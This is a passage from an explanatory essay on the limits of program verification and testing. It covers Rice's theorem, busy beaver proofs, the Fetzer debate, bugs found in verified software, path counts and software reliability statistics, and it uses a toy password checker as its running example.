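run Q on y and output its result
```

If M stops on x, T always reaches its last line and gives the same output as Q for every y, so T has the property. If M never stops on x, T never gets past its second line, so it behaves like the program that never stops and therefore lacks the property. Applying the test to the text of T would therefore tell us whether M stops on x, without running T. Since M and x could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the program that never stops has the property, the same argument works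 with the opposite property, because a test for one is also a test for the other.

For the password, Q can be the single instruction `print secret`. T then prints the password if and only if M stops on x. An auditor can see the print instruction in T, but has to determine whether M stops on x to know whether any run reaches it, and that could be arbitrarily hard.

The theorem doesn't cover running time, because two programs with the same outputs can take different times. Some questions about time are easy to decide. We can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input by following it for that many steps. But there is no general test for the timing leak either, because if we put M in front of the leaky checker, the time until "refused" depends on the stored password only if M stops.

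### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof about a particular program, or a method that works for most of the programs people write. For example, a tool called T2 can prove automatically that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

A short argument shows that the checker prints the correct answer when the debug setting is off. Each time the program is about to test the loop's condition, i is between 1 and 9 and the first i − 1 letters of the guess are right. This is true at the start, when i is 1 and no letters have been compared. The loop's body runs only if i is at most 8 and letter i is right, so the statement is still true after i goes up by one. The loop must end because i cannot go up more than eight times. When it ends, either i is 9 and all eight letters are right, or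 letter i is wrong. The last line prints the correct answer in both cases.

This way of arguing is called the method of inductive assertions, after the statements attached to points in the program. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traced it to Turing and John von Neumann, who each used it to prove a small program correct long before Robert Floyd put it in general form in 1967.

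Rice's theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory and no new input has only finitely many states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle we can always find out whether it stops, but a memory of only a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Limiting the input can also leave too many cases to check. The checker has about 8.7 × 10²² combinations of guess, stored password and debug setting, and trying them all at a billion runs a second would take about 2.8 million years. The one-paragraph argument above covers every run with debugging off. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model that accepts prompts only up to a fixed length either, but such a model has far more possible inputs than the checker, and nobody can read its weights line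 by line.

### A very short program with a very long run

A short program can run for a long time. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game, which uses Turing machines, a very simple kind of program. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each holding 0 or 1, and reads one square at a time. A table specifies what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a tape of zeros and eventually stops.

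The following table is a complete program with five states. It starts in state A.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter C |
| B | write 1, move right, enter C | write 1, move right, enter B |
| C | write 1, move right, enter D | write 0, move left, enter E |
| D | write 1, move left, enter A | write 1, move left, enter D |
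| E | stop | write 0, move left, enter A |

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A modern computer can easily confirm this by running it, but proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping took until 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which was produced by an online collaboration whose contributors mostly had no academic post.

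There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. The collaboration reduced these to 181,385,789 by filling in an entry only once a run reached it and by ignoring differences in state names. They had to establish whether each machine stops. Running a machine can't prove that it never stops unless it visibly repeats itself, so contributors wrote algorithms that prove that large families of machines never stop. These algorithms all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take over 10³⁵ years at a billion steps a second.

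Analysis therefore succeeded on all the five-state machines, despite Rice's theorem, but it may not succeed on all those with six states. Blanchard and colleagues describe a six-state machine, Antihydra, whose behaviour amounts to a question about numbers. A sequence starts at 8, and each number x is followed by 3x/2 if x is even or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate makes this extremely unlikely, but nobody has a proof, and the problem resembles others that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

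A 25-state Turing machine can be written that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. To establish from its fifty table entries that this machine runs forever, one would have to prove the conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Another machine, with 748 states, stops only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, it runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that those axioms are not enough to prove that it does.

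### Overestimates and underestimates

Most of the collaboration's algorithms deliberately overestimate which configurations a machine will reach, where a configuration is the state, the tape and the position on it. They look for a larger, simpler set that contains the starting configuration and that no step can leave. If no configuration in this set makes the machine stop, the machine never stops.

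Static analysis, which is the automatic examination of programs without running them, often uses the same idea. Consider this fragment, in which k is a whole number from 0 to 9:

```
read k
a := k + 1
b := k
if a = b then print secret
```

Suppose an analyser tracks only the smallest and largest value each variable can take. It finds that a is between 1 and 10 and b is between 0 and 9. These ranges overlap, so the analyser can't rule out that a equals b, and it warns that the program may print the password. The warning is a false alarm, because a is always one more than b. The analyser lost this fact when it replaced the exact pairs of values with two separate ranges.

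Such an analyser is nevertheless sound, which means it never misses a run that prints the password. Other tools underestimate what a program can do, for example by examining only some inputs. The next table compares a tool that tracks ranges with one that tries k from 0 to 4, for different conditions in the fragment's last line.

| Condition for printing the password | Tool that tracks ranges | Tool that tries k from 0 to 4 | What the program does |
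|---|---|---|---|
| a = b | Warning | No warning | Never prints it |
| a = 3 | Warning | Warning | Prints it when k is 2 |
| a = 8 | Warning | No warning | Prints it when k is 7 |
| a = 20 | No warning | No warning | Never prints it |

If the tool that overestimates gives no warning, this fragment cannot print the password. If the tool that underestimates gives a warning, there is a real run that prints the password. A warning from the first tool or no warning from the second proves nothing, so anyone who reads "no warnings" in a report has to know which kind of tool produced it.

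A better analyser could avoid a false alarm about a = b by also recording the differences between variables. This takes more work, and no improvement can remove every false alarm. A sound analyser that always finished and never raised a false alarm would decide the property correctly for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Language designers can avoid the difficulty by accepting fewer programs. In many languages, the compiler rejects any program in which it can't confirm that numbers are used as numbers and text as text. This excludes some programs that would have run without trouble, but every program that passes is free of that type of mistake. A customer can similarly refuse software that comes without a proof. This leaves the supplier to find the proof, which is harder than the mechanical task of checking it.

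### What a proof of correctness assumes

A proof of correctness shows that, if certain assumptions are true, every run of the program meets the specification, including runs that nobody would think of trying.

One assumption is that the specification describes what people want. The checker's specification does not, because it leaves out the timing leak.

A proof also depends on a model of the language and the machine. The checker's loop continues "while i <= n and guess[i] = secret[i]". When i reaches 9, the first half of this condition is false, and in C the program skips the second half. Standard Pascal lets the compiler decide whether to skip it, so a program might look up the ninth letter of an eight-letter word, and could crash or read unrelated memory. The proof that the checker always gives the right answer relies on an unstated assumption that "and" works as it does in C.

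The third assumption is that the surrounding software works, including the compiler, the operating system and the program that checked the proof. Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that programmers think about a machine's word length and memory but mostly don't plan for faults in the hardware, the operating system or the compiler. People who verify the design of a secure system typically assume that nobody can break the encryption it uses. Paulson thinks each such assumption needs attention, though not necessarily a formal proof.

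The busy beaver proof has unusually few assumptions of this kind. The collaboration wrote it for Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121-line file that contains the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The machines in the theorem are mathematical objects, so the proof doesn't have to model the behaviour of a compiler or processor.

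### The dispute over Fetzer's argument

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that the idea of proving programs correct rests on confusing algorithms with the programs that machines execute. On his account, an algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it by deduction, but an executable program is a causal model of that structure. We can know what a physical system will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

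Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it in any given environment. Fetzer took this as a claim about physical computers.

Ten researchers in the field replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a position that nobody held, since published work had carefully described the limits of proofs. Fetzer answered that he had found the position in Hoare and Dijkstra. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

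Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) reports a reply to Fetzer by Bevier, Smith and Young, who argued that one can extend the mathematical description of a machine down to single logic gates. At that level, they said, a physical gate differs too little from its mathematical counterpart to support Fetzer's conclusion. If so small a difference did support it, they thought, physical science would be impossible too. Dobson and Randell regarded a proof as evidence that a program will execute correctly, a hypothesis that we can refute but never prove.

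Barwise, a logician, thought both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about a model applies to the world as far as the model fits, and usually only experience can show how well it fits. This is true of all applied mathematics. An astronomer, for example, can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where the satellite will be.

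The division between abstract and physical programs is also less clear-cut than it appears in Fetzer's argument. The philosopher James Moor, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that every program has some physical form, even if it is only a piece of paper. Barwise deals with this by distinguishing the program as a type, which proofs are about, from its physical instances, which cause computers to act.

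Little disagreement remained after this exchange. Fetzer and Martin (1990) were still arguing bitterly in an online newsgroup, but Fetzer wrote there that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and Charlie Martin conceded that Fetzer's distinction was right, though not new. Fetzer was correct that no proof guarantees what a physical machine will do, but neither does testing, so his point is no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

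An earlier objection has lost more of its force. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, and that nobody will read long, boring proofs about programs. The history of the busy beaver partly supports their argument. For the four-state proof he published in 1983, Allen Brady settled the last difficult machines by studying printouts until he was satisfied that none would stop, and readers had to take his word for it. A proof checked in Coq has since confirmed his result, and anyone can repeat the check for five states in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. That check is itself a physical process, as Fetzer would point out, but a hardware fault is unlikely to produce the same false result on many different computers.

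### What testers found in verified software

How far the models fit is something we can investigate by looking for failures in software that people have proved correct.

A compiler bug can invalidate conclusions drawn from source code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a number that each version printed at the end. If one version disagreed with the majority, its compiler was probably at fault. Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, because compilers can disagree about those without any of them being wrong. About one program in ten apparently never stopped, and the researchers cut these off after a time limit.

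"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 previously unknown bugs reported to 11 development teams over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger.

CompCert's developers had proved much of it correct, and the bugs Csmith found were all outside the proofs. Six were in the front end, which the proofs did not cover at the time, and caused silent mistranslations. Two others came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had left it out because they expected the next program in the chain to reject numbers that were too big, and it did. The main developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues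 tested the early 2011 development version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. In every other compiler they tested, they had found bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. These results support the proofs, but only for the kinds of program Csmith could generate, which were programs without text strings, fractional numbers or procedures that call themselves.

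*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even if messages arrive late or a computer crashes. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, disturbing the network and file system during tests, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

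| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a request to take effect only once if the network duplicated it |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, incorrect programs passed the check |
| Code connecting the proved part to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
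| Protocols (the rules for keeping the copies consistent) | 0 | |

A correct proof failed to protect Chapar's users because Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. An old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one, and a user could then see a reply without being able to see the request it answered. In Verdi, a user could hide a second command inside the name of a data item, and the server would carry it out.

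Fonseca and colleagues searched for mistakes in the protocols for more than eight months and found none, although their survey of known bugs in mature systems without proofs turned up many. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and because the study concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, it may have missed bugs in the operating system or elsewhere. Still, its results agree with those for CompCert, in that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered and the failures came from assumptions about everything else.

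Most of the faulty assumptions were in a few hundred lines of code where the verified part meets the rest of the system. The researchers built tests for this interface code, but not for the verified code, and detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A team with a finished proof and limited time for testing would do well to test the interface first.

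## Counting the possible runs, and what testing some of them shows

A program of ordinary length has far more possible runs than anyone could carry out, so a tester has to run some and draw conclusions about the rest. The password checker has roughly 8.7 × 10²² possible runs but only 18 execution paths, because the debug setting is either on or off and the loop's body runs between zero and eight times (2 × 9 = 18). Runs on the same path execute the same instructions in the same order and differ only in the letters they work on.

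### How branches and loops multiply paths

Suppose a program has several two-way branches, one after another, and the outcome of each doesn't depend on the others. Each branch doubles the number of possible paths, so two branches give four paths, three give eight, and K give 2^K. A program of M lines with one such branch every N lines has M/N branches and therefore 2^(M/N) paths. A 1,000-line program with a branch every ten lines has 2^100 paths, or about 10³⁰, and adding another ten lines would double that number.

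The number of paths depends on how the branches are arranged as well as how many there are. Bang, Aydin and Bultan, in *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs*, point out that K branches give only K + 1 paths if each one is inside the "else" part of the one before it, because a run leaves the chain as soon as one condition is true. A hundred branches can therefore produce between 101 and about 10³⁰ paths.

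A loop lets a run pass the same branch many times. If the body of a loop contains one two-way branch and runs 100 times, those few lines have as many paths as the 1,000-line program. If nothing limits the number of repetitions, there are infinitely many paths, and we can only count those up to a given length. Bang and colleagues built a tool that does this for Java methods (procedures). For a method that resets two lists one after the other, the number of paths grows with the square of the maximum length n. For a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search, it grows roughly as 1.17^n.

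Most methods are much simpler. In Java's standard library, about 60% have exactly one path, and only about 10% have a count that keeps growing as longer paths are allowed. But the tool treats a call to another method as a single step, so these figures leave out the paths inside the called methods.

### Threads and prompts

A program can have many runs even without a branch if it has several threads, as many programs do. Threads are sequences of steps that the computer carries out side by side, switching between them at moments the programmer doesn't control. Suppose a program has two threads of ten steps each. The order within each thread is fixed, so a run is determined by which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first thread. There are 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways to choose them. With three threads of ten steps each, there are 30! / (10! × 10! × 10!) ways to interleave the steps,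 or about 5.6 trillion.

Dijkstra's program that counts people as they enter a room shows why the order can matter. Suppose the room has two doors, each with its own thread. When somebody comes in, that door's thread reads the shared counter and writes back a value one higher. If two people enter at the same moment, the two reads and two writes can happen in six orders. In two of these, one thread finishes before the other starts, and the counter correctly goes up by two. In the other four, both threads read the old value, and the counter goes up by only one. The six orders are not equally likely. If the steps take a millionth of a second, two people will hardly ever enter close enough together for the steps to overlap, and a tester who repeats the test may never see the fault again.

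A language model has a large number of possible runs because it has a large number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, or about 10^470. Branches in the program add almost nothing to this number. In the plainest design, the computer performs the same multiplications and additions for every prompt of a given length, so these prompts all follow the same path up to the first token of the answer. Counting paths is therefore a poor way to measure how varied such a system's behaviour can be.

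### Why a large count can mislead

The code determines all of these runs without listing them. A large number of possible runs doesn't necessarily mean that we know little about the program.

Some counted paths cannot occur in any run. A tool that ignores the conditions in the checker's code would find 36 paths with at most eight repetitions of the loop, because it would let each of the 18 real paths end in either "accepted" or "refused". Half of the 36 are impossible, such as the path on which the first letter is wrong and the guess is accepted. Bang and colleagues therefore describe their results as upper bounds.

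Many runs are also equivalent for the tester's purpose. If two threads share no data, all 184,756 interleavings leave the computer in the same final state, so a tester who cares only about that state needs to try just one.

Even when every path is possible and they all differ, a short proof can cover them. Here is a program that counts how many of 100 switches are on:

```
total := 0
if switch[1] = on then total := total + 1
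if switch[2] = on then total := total + 1
...
if switch[100] = on then total := total + 1
```

A program that counts how many of 100 switches are on has 2^100 paths (about 10³⁰), one for each setting of the switches, so nobody could test them all. But after each line, the total equals the number of switches that are on among those examined so far. This is true at the start, when the total is 0, and each line keeps it true. This proves that the final total is correct on every path, and the same argument would work for a list of switches of any length.

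A count of paths can also mislead in the other direction, because a program can pass a test on every path and still be wrong. The version of the checker with a 7 typed instead of an 8 ignores the last letter and has 16 paths. To reach the two that end in "accepted", a tester would naturally enter the right password, which the checker would correctly accept, so all 16 tests would pass. The fault appears only if the tester follows one of those two paths with a guess whose last letter is wrong.

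### Symons and Horner's argument

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, used path counts to argue that science which depends on software differs fundamentally from science which doesn't. Researchers who use no software can describe how their errors are distributed, at least in part, by drawing a random sample and applying standard statistics. A sample of about 100 is typically enough. Symons and Horner say we can't assume this works for software errors, because programs are full of instructions of the form "if x, then do y". Standard statistics treats errors as random variables, which they say don't allow for such conditions.

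Symons and Horner argue that, without statistics, the only known general method for finding the distribution of errors in a program is to test every path, which takes too long for any program of more than about 300 lines. Most scientific programs have over 50,000 lines. They conclude that we cannot know the distribution of errors in such programs, or in the parts of science that rely on them.

Their figures assume one test per second, which they consider faster than people could work, since somebody has to design each test and check its result. At that rate, testing every path through a 1,000-line program with a branch every ten lines would take about 10¹³ times as long as the universe will last, which they estimate at ten billion years. The limit of 300 lines comes from allowing five to ten years for testing, but it contains an arithmetic error. A 300-line program has 2^30 paths, which is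 about 10⁹ rather than roughly 10⁸, and testing them all would take 34 years. Correcting the error only lowers the limit to about 280 lines. Faster testing doesn't help much, because a machine that tested a million paths per second could handle only 20 more branches, or 200 more lines.

Symons and Horner considered several ways around the problem. One is to use programs that test other programs, but those need testing too. Another is to restrict a program to the conditions in which it has been tested, but then somebody has to make sure that it never leaves them. They accept that not every path matters in practice. Nobody needs to test how a car's airbag controller behaves at over 300 miles per hour, for example, though they insist that we then know nothing about what it would do. They think people have to test every path in a pacemaker's software, which they note typically has very few.

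The claim that we know nothing about untested cases is too strong. We know what the switch counter does for every setting without running it. Symons and Horner also report a study by Les Hatton, who examined about fifteen scientific programs of at least 50,000 lines and found their results accurate to one significant digit at most. This is good evidence that errors in scientific software deserve attention, and Hatton learned about the size of those errors without testing every path.

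### The replies of Angius and Primiero

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, compared the problem of untested paths with an old one in all empirical science. A physicist who has checked a law in many cases still has to justify applying it to all of them. Like Barwise, he also pointed out that physicists and users of formal methods both have to ask how well a model fits the world.

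Angius also thought that static analysis and model checking could describe the errors in software. In model checking, a tool searches all the states of a model of the program for violations of a requirement. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, agreed that both methods are valuable and that engineers use them too little. But they answered that a static analyser cannot account for conditions that depend on values known only when the program runs, and that model checking examines models of software, not software itself. They had claimed only that no known method works for software in general.

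This answer protects their conclusion by making it weaker. Given Rice's theorem, we should not expect a method that works for every program, but a scientist usually needs to know about only one program. Static analysis also does not always require the values in a run. The range-tracking tool in the previous section covered every possible input at once. The objection to model checking is correct, but like Fetzer's point about proofs, it applies to all applied mathematics. Angius therefore seems right that software is a hard case of a familiar problem, although sudden jumps in its behaviour do make it harder. Unlike a bridge, which will hold nine tonnes if it holds ten, a program that handles the input 10 correctly may fail on 9.

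Primiero (2014), in *On the ontology of the computing process*, was more sympathetic. He took the number of paths as a measure of how uncertain a program's outcome is, and suggested that relying on software in science is partly a matter of trust, like relying on an expert. He also warned that the more people trust a program, the less closely they look at it. Horner and Symons replied that the number of paths is often definite, and that the limits it imposes are the same for every user. The switch counter supports their first point, but it is also evidence against their own use of path numbers, because its result is certain even though it has 10³⁰ paths.

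### Random inputs make failure a random event

The weakest step in Symons and Horner's argument is the claim that conditional instructions defeat ordinary statistics. Suppose we draw inputs at random according to an operational profile, run the program on each, and write down 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. This number is a random variable, however many branches the program has. The branches help determine which inputs lead to failure, and the failure rate p is the total probability of drawing one of those inputs.

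Engineers have defended this reasoning for decades against the objection that software is deterministic. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that a program considered alone is either correct or incorrect, but argue that its failures occur at random because its surroundings supply an unpredictable series of inputs. Littlewood (2015) made the same reply in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He wrote that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail in exactly those circumstances, but we don't know when they will next arise.

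Symons and Horner later defended their claim in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* by supposing that a large program contains a part whose errors don't form a random variable. A finite sample could miss that part, and the tester would then wrongly apply statistics to the whole program. But if the inputs come from a stated profile, failures in that part do have a probability. A sample may still miss a part that runs seldom reach, but statisticians allow for this ordinary sampling risk when they attach a confidence level to a result.

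In the 2014 paper, Symons and Horner also calculate how large a sample would have to be. They treat each path as a separate dimension, so one path needs a sample of 100, two need 10,000, and a program with 10⁸ paths needs an impossible number. This calculation might be relevant to someone who wanted a separate result for every path. Estimating how often the program fails overall doesn't require such a large sample, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a large country than for a small one.

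Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "the distribution of errors" means. Random testing can estimate how often a program fails in a given use, but it can't identify all the faulty paths. Symons and Horner are right that, for long programs, trying all the paths won't identify them either.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a program has completed n independent runs without failure, on inputs drawn at random from the operational profile. If its failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, a failure rate above 3/n would give the program less than about a 5% chance of completing all n runs without failure. Statisticians therefore say that the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

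For example, 3,000 clean runs support the claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. The calculation does not depend on the number of paths, so the conclusion holds even if the program has 10³⁰ paths and the test has visited at most 3,000 of them. This is because a path that is rarely taken in use adds very little to the failure rate.

A clean record is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, a program that has run for n hours without failing has a probability of n / (n + m) of running for another m hours without failing. After one clean year, the chance of a second is one in two, and the chance of ten more clean years is one in eleven.

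**The estimate holds only for the profile the inputs came from.** The faulty checker that ignores the last letter shows how much this can matter. The table's figure for mistyping is invented.

| Who enters the guesses | How often the faulty checker accepts a wrong guess |
|---|---|
| Somebody who types eight random letters | About once in 8.4 billion guesses |
| The account's owner, who gets only the last letter wrong once in every 200 logins | Once in 200 logins |
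| An attacker who uses the timing leak to find the letters one by one | Usually within 182 guesses |

A tester could enter a billion random guesses and still have an 89% chance of seeing no failure. The resulting bound of three in a billion would be correct for random guesses, but useless to the bank. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stressed that a program's reliability is really its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

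The 3/n rule also requires independent runs with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think most programs don't meet this requirement. They describe a program that adds one to a counter on each run. The counter can only go up to 65,535, after which it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule would put the failure rate below about one in 22,000, yet the next run is certain to fail. Another of their example programs mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

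Both examples are sound warnings, but they are about how people apply the rule. The contents of memory and the date are part of the conditions of a run, and in these examples nobody drew them at random. A tester could treat the whole period between restarts as one run, or set the clock to randomly chosen dates. If the computer restarts every night, the counter may never reach its limit. Littlewood accepts that the simple formulas don't fit all systems and says that users have to show that their own system meets the formulas' conditions. Daniels and Tudor do establish that this can be very hard, since the tester may not know that the program depends on the date.

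A profile can also change when users learn something new. Daniels and Tudor mention that Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel 97 contained a hidden flight simulator. To start it, users had to open a new worksheet, go to a particular range of cells, press Tab, and click a certain icon while holding down two keys. Random samples of office work would almost never have included this sequence. Once the instructions were public, anyone curious could follow them, and the old samples no longer described what users did.

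### Finding faults and estimating how often they matter

Suppose a program fails in six of 3,000 random runs. We can estimate that it fails in about one run in 500, but we cannot tell from the rate alone whether one fault caused all six failures or six faults caused one each, or where in the code the faults are.

Choosing tests deliberately is usually a better way to find faults. Anyone who thought about how a password checker might go wrong would try a guess with only the last letter wrong, and would catch the 7 in the first line. Daniels and Tudor note that errors tend to occur at the limits of a permitted range and that faults cluster. In one library of mathematical routines, about 80% of the components had no known faults, so after finding one fault it makes sense to look for others nearby. But tests chosen this way don't yield a failure rate, because they don't reflect how often each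 situation arises in use. If a team finds ten faults in a hundred such tests, it can't conclude that customers will see a failure in every tenth run.

At a NATO conference in Rome in 1969, Dijkstra remarked, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." This is true of tests on their own, unless there are few enough cases to try them all. If we also know something about the code, a few tests can show more. Suppose we can see from the text that a program multiplies its input by one fixed number and adds another, and that its arithmetic is exact, but we can't read the two numbers. Then correct results for two different inputs prove that the program is correct for every input. Tests can also support claims about how often a program fails. Three thousand clean runs are good evidence that any faults in the program rarely cause failures in that kind of use, though they don't show that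 it has no faults.

### One failure in a billion hours

A failure rate of one in 1,000 or one in a million is worth knowing for most software, but it is far too high for an airliner's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

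By the 3/n rule, supporting this claim with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 340 years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, gives the same figure of 3 × 10⁹ hours for its most demanding level. DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because confidence in the available methods was too low.

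Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the expected wait for the first failure of a program that just met this requirement was over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

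They found an exception for systems that seldom have to act, because a tester can run through years of their use in an afternoon. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. The expected testing time is over a million years if the system receives ten inputs per second in use, but 1.3 years if it receives one per day and 16 days if it receives one per month. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs per second, and systems with infrequent inputs often take much longer than a tenth of a second to process each one.

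Correcting faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that steep trend continued, the programmers would have to find and remove 23 faults to reach the required level. The last faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the final one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. For the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

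Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and correcting it brings less improvement. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor should not automatically count failure-free hours from before the change as evidence about the changed program.

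Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program that check each other. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. Supporting the claimed failure rate for each version would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies could complete in about four months. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

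Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment on moderately rare failures by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written programs were each very reliable but failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hatton later calculated from the same data that three versions with a majority vote were still five to nine times as reliable as a single one, which is far less than the improvement calculated by assuming independence.

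Very low failure rates therefore usually become known only after a system has been in service for a long time. Littlewood estimates that the critical computers in aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of flight hours. Regulators have to decide whether a new aircraft type may carry passengers before such a record exists. Littlewood recalls a regulator saying that it might be best not to fly on a new type until it has completed a few million hours without a failure.

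## Tracing an observed behaviour to the code, the settings or the surroundings

To find out what to repair in a program, an engineer needs to know more than how often it fails. One way to start is to compare a failed run with a successful one. Suppose a shop complains that the password checker showed a stored password on the screen. The programmer enters the same guess on an office computer and sees only "refused".

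Before looking for the cause, the programmer has to make the password appear again, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a change had helped. The programmer can do this by copying the shop's compiled file, stored passwords, settings and operating system to a spare machine. The programmer then replaces one part of the copy at a time, restoring the original part before replacing the next.

| Part replaced in the copy of the shop's system | Does the password still appear? |
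|---|---|
| The guess | Yes |
| The operating system, with the office's version | Yes |
| The compiled file, with the office's version | Yes |
| The debug setting, from on to off | No |

Switching the debugging setting on at the office makes the password appear there too. The code is also a cause. Replacing the compiled file made no difference because the office's file contains the same leftover line that prints the password. Swapping parts between two systems can only reveal causes that the systems don't share, so the programmer has to change the code to test it. Without that line, the password stays off the screen even when debugging is on. The same kind of substitution works for a language model's answer, where either the prompt or the model could be the cause.

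Intermittent failures require more test runs. If a program used to fail in one run out of ten, the programmer needs about 30 clean runs to be 95% confident that a change has helped, according to the 3/n rule from the previous section.

### Cutting down a failing input

Often the only known difference between a good run and a bad one is a long input, most of which is irrelevant. Suppose a text editor crashes on closing after somebody has done eight things in a blank document: typed a title, switched to bold, turned on the spelling checker, zoomed in, typed a paragraph, inserted an empty table, zoomed out and saved. There are 256 possible combinations of these actions, counting all of them and none of them. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes an algorithm called delta debugging that finds the relevant actions without trying every combination.

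A simplified version tries leaving out half of the actions, then pairs, then single actions. Whenever the editor still crashes without them, the procedure discards those actions and continues with the rest.

| Run | Actions performed | Result | Actions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No crash | |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No crash | |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Crash | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No crash | |
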